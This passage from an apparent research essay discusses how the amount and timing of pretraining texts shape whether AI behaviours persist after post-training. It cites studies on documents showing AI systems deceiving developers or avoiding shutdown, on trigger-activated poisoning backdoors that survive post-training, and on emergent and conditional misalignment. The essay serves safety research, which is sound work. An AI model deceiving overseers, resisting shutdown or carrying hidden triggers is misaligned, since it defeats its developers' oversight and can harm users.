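Whether a rare behaviour survives training also depends on how many texts show the opposite behaviour, because a model trained to predict text learns how often people do something in a given situation. Suppose a corpus contains 200,000 descriptions of a dispatcher planning a lorry route, and the dispatcher checks for closures in 40 of them. A model that imitated the corpus perfectly would check in one plan out of 5,000. It could have learned the behaviour well but would rarely show it unless the prompt suggested an unusually careful dispatcher. Facts seldom have this problem because few texts contradict them. For example, few texts name a capital of Aruba other than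 Oranjestad.

Post-training can then change the default. If it rewards careful planning, a behaviour that was rare in the corpus may become standard, because the model is already capable of it. If it rewards short answers, the same behaviour may disappear, although nobody meant to remove it.

### Texts about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Tice and colleagues tested this for misbehaviour by AI systems, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in mid-training. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the data, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and acts either well or badly.

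The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. For 2,671 of them, the researchers had generated documents about similar scenarios, on average about 2,800 of each kind per question. All models then got the same post-training, which consisted of 2.15 million example conversations followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. This table gives the percentage of bad choices on the 2,671 questions:

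| Added documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Good behaviour, throughout training | 9% | 9% |
| Good behaviour, in mid-training only | 6% | 14% |
| Good behaviour, in the last 1% only | 1% | 9% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout training | 51% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour, in mid-training only | 67% | 42% |
| Bad behaviour, in the last 1% only | 74% | 43% |

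The figures after post-training come from prompts that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, while the prompts for the earlier figures described it only as an AI. Comparisons within a column are therefore safer than comparisons across a row.

As expected, training on documents about good behaviour made the model behave better. After post-training, the model that had trained on them throughout chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model without added documents. On the other 1,503 questions, which had no matching documents, the rates were 7 and 31 percent.

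The number of documents about bad behaviour did not predict how the models turned out. The models trained on about 500 million tokens of them late in training ended up worse than the model that had none. But the model trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of them, spread over the whole run, ended up better, with 21 percent. It had trained on the same kind of material in mid-training as the model that scored 42 percent. The difference was another 5 billion tokens of bad behaviour earlier on, which should have made it worse, judging by the count alone.

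Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of unwanted behaviour make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found something similar for toxic language. Models pretrained on more toxic text recognized toxicity better and represented it more separately from other things. They produced more toxic text at first, but methods for reducing it then worked better. This advantage can shrink when there is too much toxic text in pretraining, so the best amount may lie between zero and the maximum.

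This explanation is plausible, but the 21 percent comes from a single run, because the researchers trained each model only once to limit the cost. In that run, the model's rate of bad choices fell sharply at the start of mid-training, although the proportion of documents about bad behaviour had not changed. The researchers found no obvious mistake in the set-up and can't explain the fall. Until somebody repeats the run, it isn't safe to conclude that adding examples of misbehaviour early protects a model.

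The test is also simple, since the model only chooses between two written options. Its choice shows what it predicts an AI assistant would do, but it may act differently in a long task with real tools.

### Whether post-training reaches the behaviour

The first thorough evidence on persistence came from faults that researchers planted in training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which taught one of four faults. Three faults appeared only after a trigger phrase: the model wrote gibberish, repeated the prompt or complied with harmful requests. The fourth, a bias towards one side in certain comparisons of products or facts, needed no trigger. The researchers then used ordinary post-training to turn the models into assistants.

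Three of the four faults persisted through post-training, and the gibberish did so even when only 0.001 percent of the data, or about 1 million tokens, contained the texts that taught it. Compliance with harmful requests did not persist. It was the fault closest to what post-training covered, because the safety examples came from the same collection of requests as the planted texts. Post-training probably included few if any of the comparisons, and there was no reason for it to include the trigger for gibberish. This suggests that a fault is less likely to survive when post-training covers similar material, but four faults are too few to establish a rule.

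Small differences in post-training can also determine whether a value shows at all. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added short first-person comments to about 10 percent of pretraining documents, in which an AI persona judges the text by a written set of principles. The comments made up about 0.55 percent of all tokens. The models made better choices than ordinary models on a test of moral dilemmas when the answers used in post-training were written in the same persona, but not when those answers were ordinary.

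One experiment tested whether values could survive without any support from post-training. For each of five principles, a model was trained after removing every post-training example that cited the principle. The model still cited the missing principle in its answers 21 percent as often as a model trained on all the examples. A model pretrained without the comments never cited it. The pretraining comments very rarely cited the one principle of the five that did not survive, as a frequency threshold would predict.

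But post-training can weaken a behaviour even when the training examples are unrelated to it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model scored 77 percent on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals after training on the documents, while a model trained instead on questions and answers about animals scored 40 percent. After further training on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples that had nothing to do with animals, both scored about 52 percent. Part of the convergence came from the second model improving, so the documents may still have had some effect.

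The order of training may explain why Brazilek and Tidmarsh's result differs from that of Tice and colleagues. Brazilek and Tidmarsh taught the value to a model that was already an assistant, using a small add-on to its parameters, while Tice and colleagues started with models that had not yet become assistants. The last texts before post-training may also matter. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares otherwise matched models and reports that the final stretch of pretraining affects how much later training weakens a habit of refusing requests.

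Researchers still disagree about whether values need to come early in training. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, good examples in the last 1 percent of training worked about as well as ten times as many spread over the whole run. Minder and colleagues used the same comments either throughout pretraining or only at the end. On moral dilemmas, using them only at the end barely helped. Using them throughout scored about 4 percentage points higher than that in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points higher in one with 3 billion, which had also trained on five times as much text. But using them only at the end was at least as good for resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

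The two studies differed in how closely the training data matched the test. Tice and colleagues' documents described AI systems making the kind of decision being tested, and a model can learn quickly from such direct examples. Minder and colleagues' comments were about ordinary web pages, so the model had to apply the principles to new situations when it faced the dilemmas. Early training may matter more when the model has to generalize further.

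### How many bad examples make a model misbehave broadly

In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on bad examples in one narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on other topics. Fine-tuning on correct versions of the same data has no comparable effect. The number of examples needed matters because this is the clearest case of a few texts teaching a model a much broader disposition than they show.

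*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. Performance and safety had already dropped sharply when 10 percent of the examples were incorrect, and the paper identifies 10 to 25 percent as the dangerous range. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that the effect depends on the fraction of incorrect data. In that paper, further training on 200 good examples completely suppressed the misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code.

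*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that there is a single dangerous range for the fraction of bad data, and that 200 good examples cure the misbehaviour. On average, misbehaviour rose steadily with the fraction of insecure code in the training mix. On individual questions, it sometimes peaked at a medium fraction and then declined, or appeared suddenly above some fraction. The paper also argues that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour until something in the prompt triggers it. A model that passes an ordinary test after training on 200 good examples may therefore still misbehave when a request resembles the bad training data.

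These percentages are hard to turn into counts. When bad examples replace good ones in a data set of fixed size, their number and share rise together, so we can't tell which matters. Souly and colleagues separated the two in fine-tuning by varying the amount of harmless data, and found that the number of bad examples mattered far more than their share. But the fault they studied appeared only after a trigger, so training on harmless examples didn't push the model to unlearn it. For broad misbehaviour, good examples directly counteract bad ones, so the share probably matters more.

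What a model learned in pretraining may also affect how widely the effects of later bad examples spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this in an artificial world where each task has a wanted and an unwanted variant. The models were pretrained on a mixture of both, aligned to the wanted variant, and then fine-tuned on the unwanted one in a narrow area. As the pretraining share of the unwanted variant increased, the effect of fine-tuning on other areas rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 of its effect in the fine-tuned area. A behaviour that seems gone after post-training may therefore make a model easier to corrupt. Texts about good behaviour don't seem to prevent this, since Tice and colleagues found that they did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

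### How well counts predict behaviour

Before post-training, the type of text predicts the direction of the change. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, documents about bad behaviour always made the model worse at that stage, and documents about good behaviour always made it better. The number of tokens was a poor predictor of the size of the change. About 5.5 billion tokens about bad behaviour spread over training raised the rate of bad choices by 6 points, while 500 million at the very end raised it by 29. After post-training, the type of text predicted the wrong direction in one case out of three.

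Counts should best predict behaviours that resemble facts, such as an arbitrary response to a rare phrase, because few other texts teach or contradict such a response and post-training is unlikely to include the phrase. Counts should be least predictive for broad tendencies such as honesty, which a model can learn from almost any text about people. Unfortunately, developers most want to predict these tendencies. They still have to test for them, though counts can help them decide what to test.

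### A test with planted behaviours

A better answer would require an experiment that makes predictions in advance and then checks them. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* considers pretraining many language models on different mixtures too expensive, which is why it used an artificial world. But one model can hold many planted behaviours at once, as *Train Once, Answer All* showed for other kinds of experiment. Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000, including post-training. The test could go like this:

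1. Invent 60 harmless habits, each for one kind of request. For example, when someone asks to convert a recipe, the assistant first asks how high above sea level the kitchen is. Search the corpus to make sure that it contains hardly any examples.
2. Randomly assign 12 habits each to 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 documents, and spread these over pretraining. At 500 tokens per document, they would take up about 67 million tokens, less than 0.1 percent of a corpus of 100 billion.
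3. In each group of 12, choose four habits for post-training to reward, four for it to discourage and four for it to leave out.
4. Write down a predicted rate for every habit, before and after post-training.
5. Measure each habit on about 600 ordinary requests, which is usually enough to tell a rate of 2 percent from one of 5 percent. Use another 600 that resemble the planted documents, to find habits that appear only with the right cue.
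6. Repeat the whole run with a new random assignment, because some habits will be easier to learn than others.

The habits with 0 documents show what post-training can teach without help from pretraining. The researchers would compare the predictions' errors with the errors from predicting the average rate for every habit. If predictions based on counts are barely more accurate, the count is little help in predicting which habits survive.

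The test should also include families of related habits, because arbitrary habits are the easy case. For example, five ways of double-checking an answer could get 200 documents each, alongside an unrelated habit with 200 and another with 1,000. If each related habit becomes as common in the model's behaviour as the one with 1,000 documents, the model has pooled them into a single disposition, and a developer would have to count documents across the whole family. If each is only as common as the unrelated habit with 200, counting each habit's documents separately would be enough.
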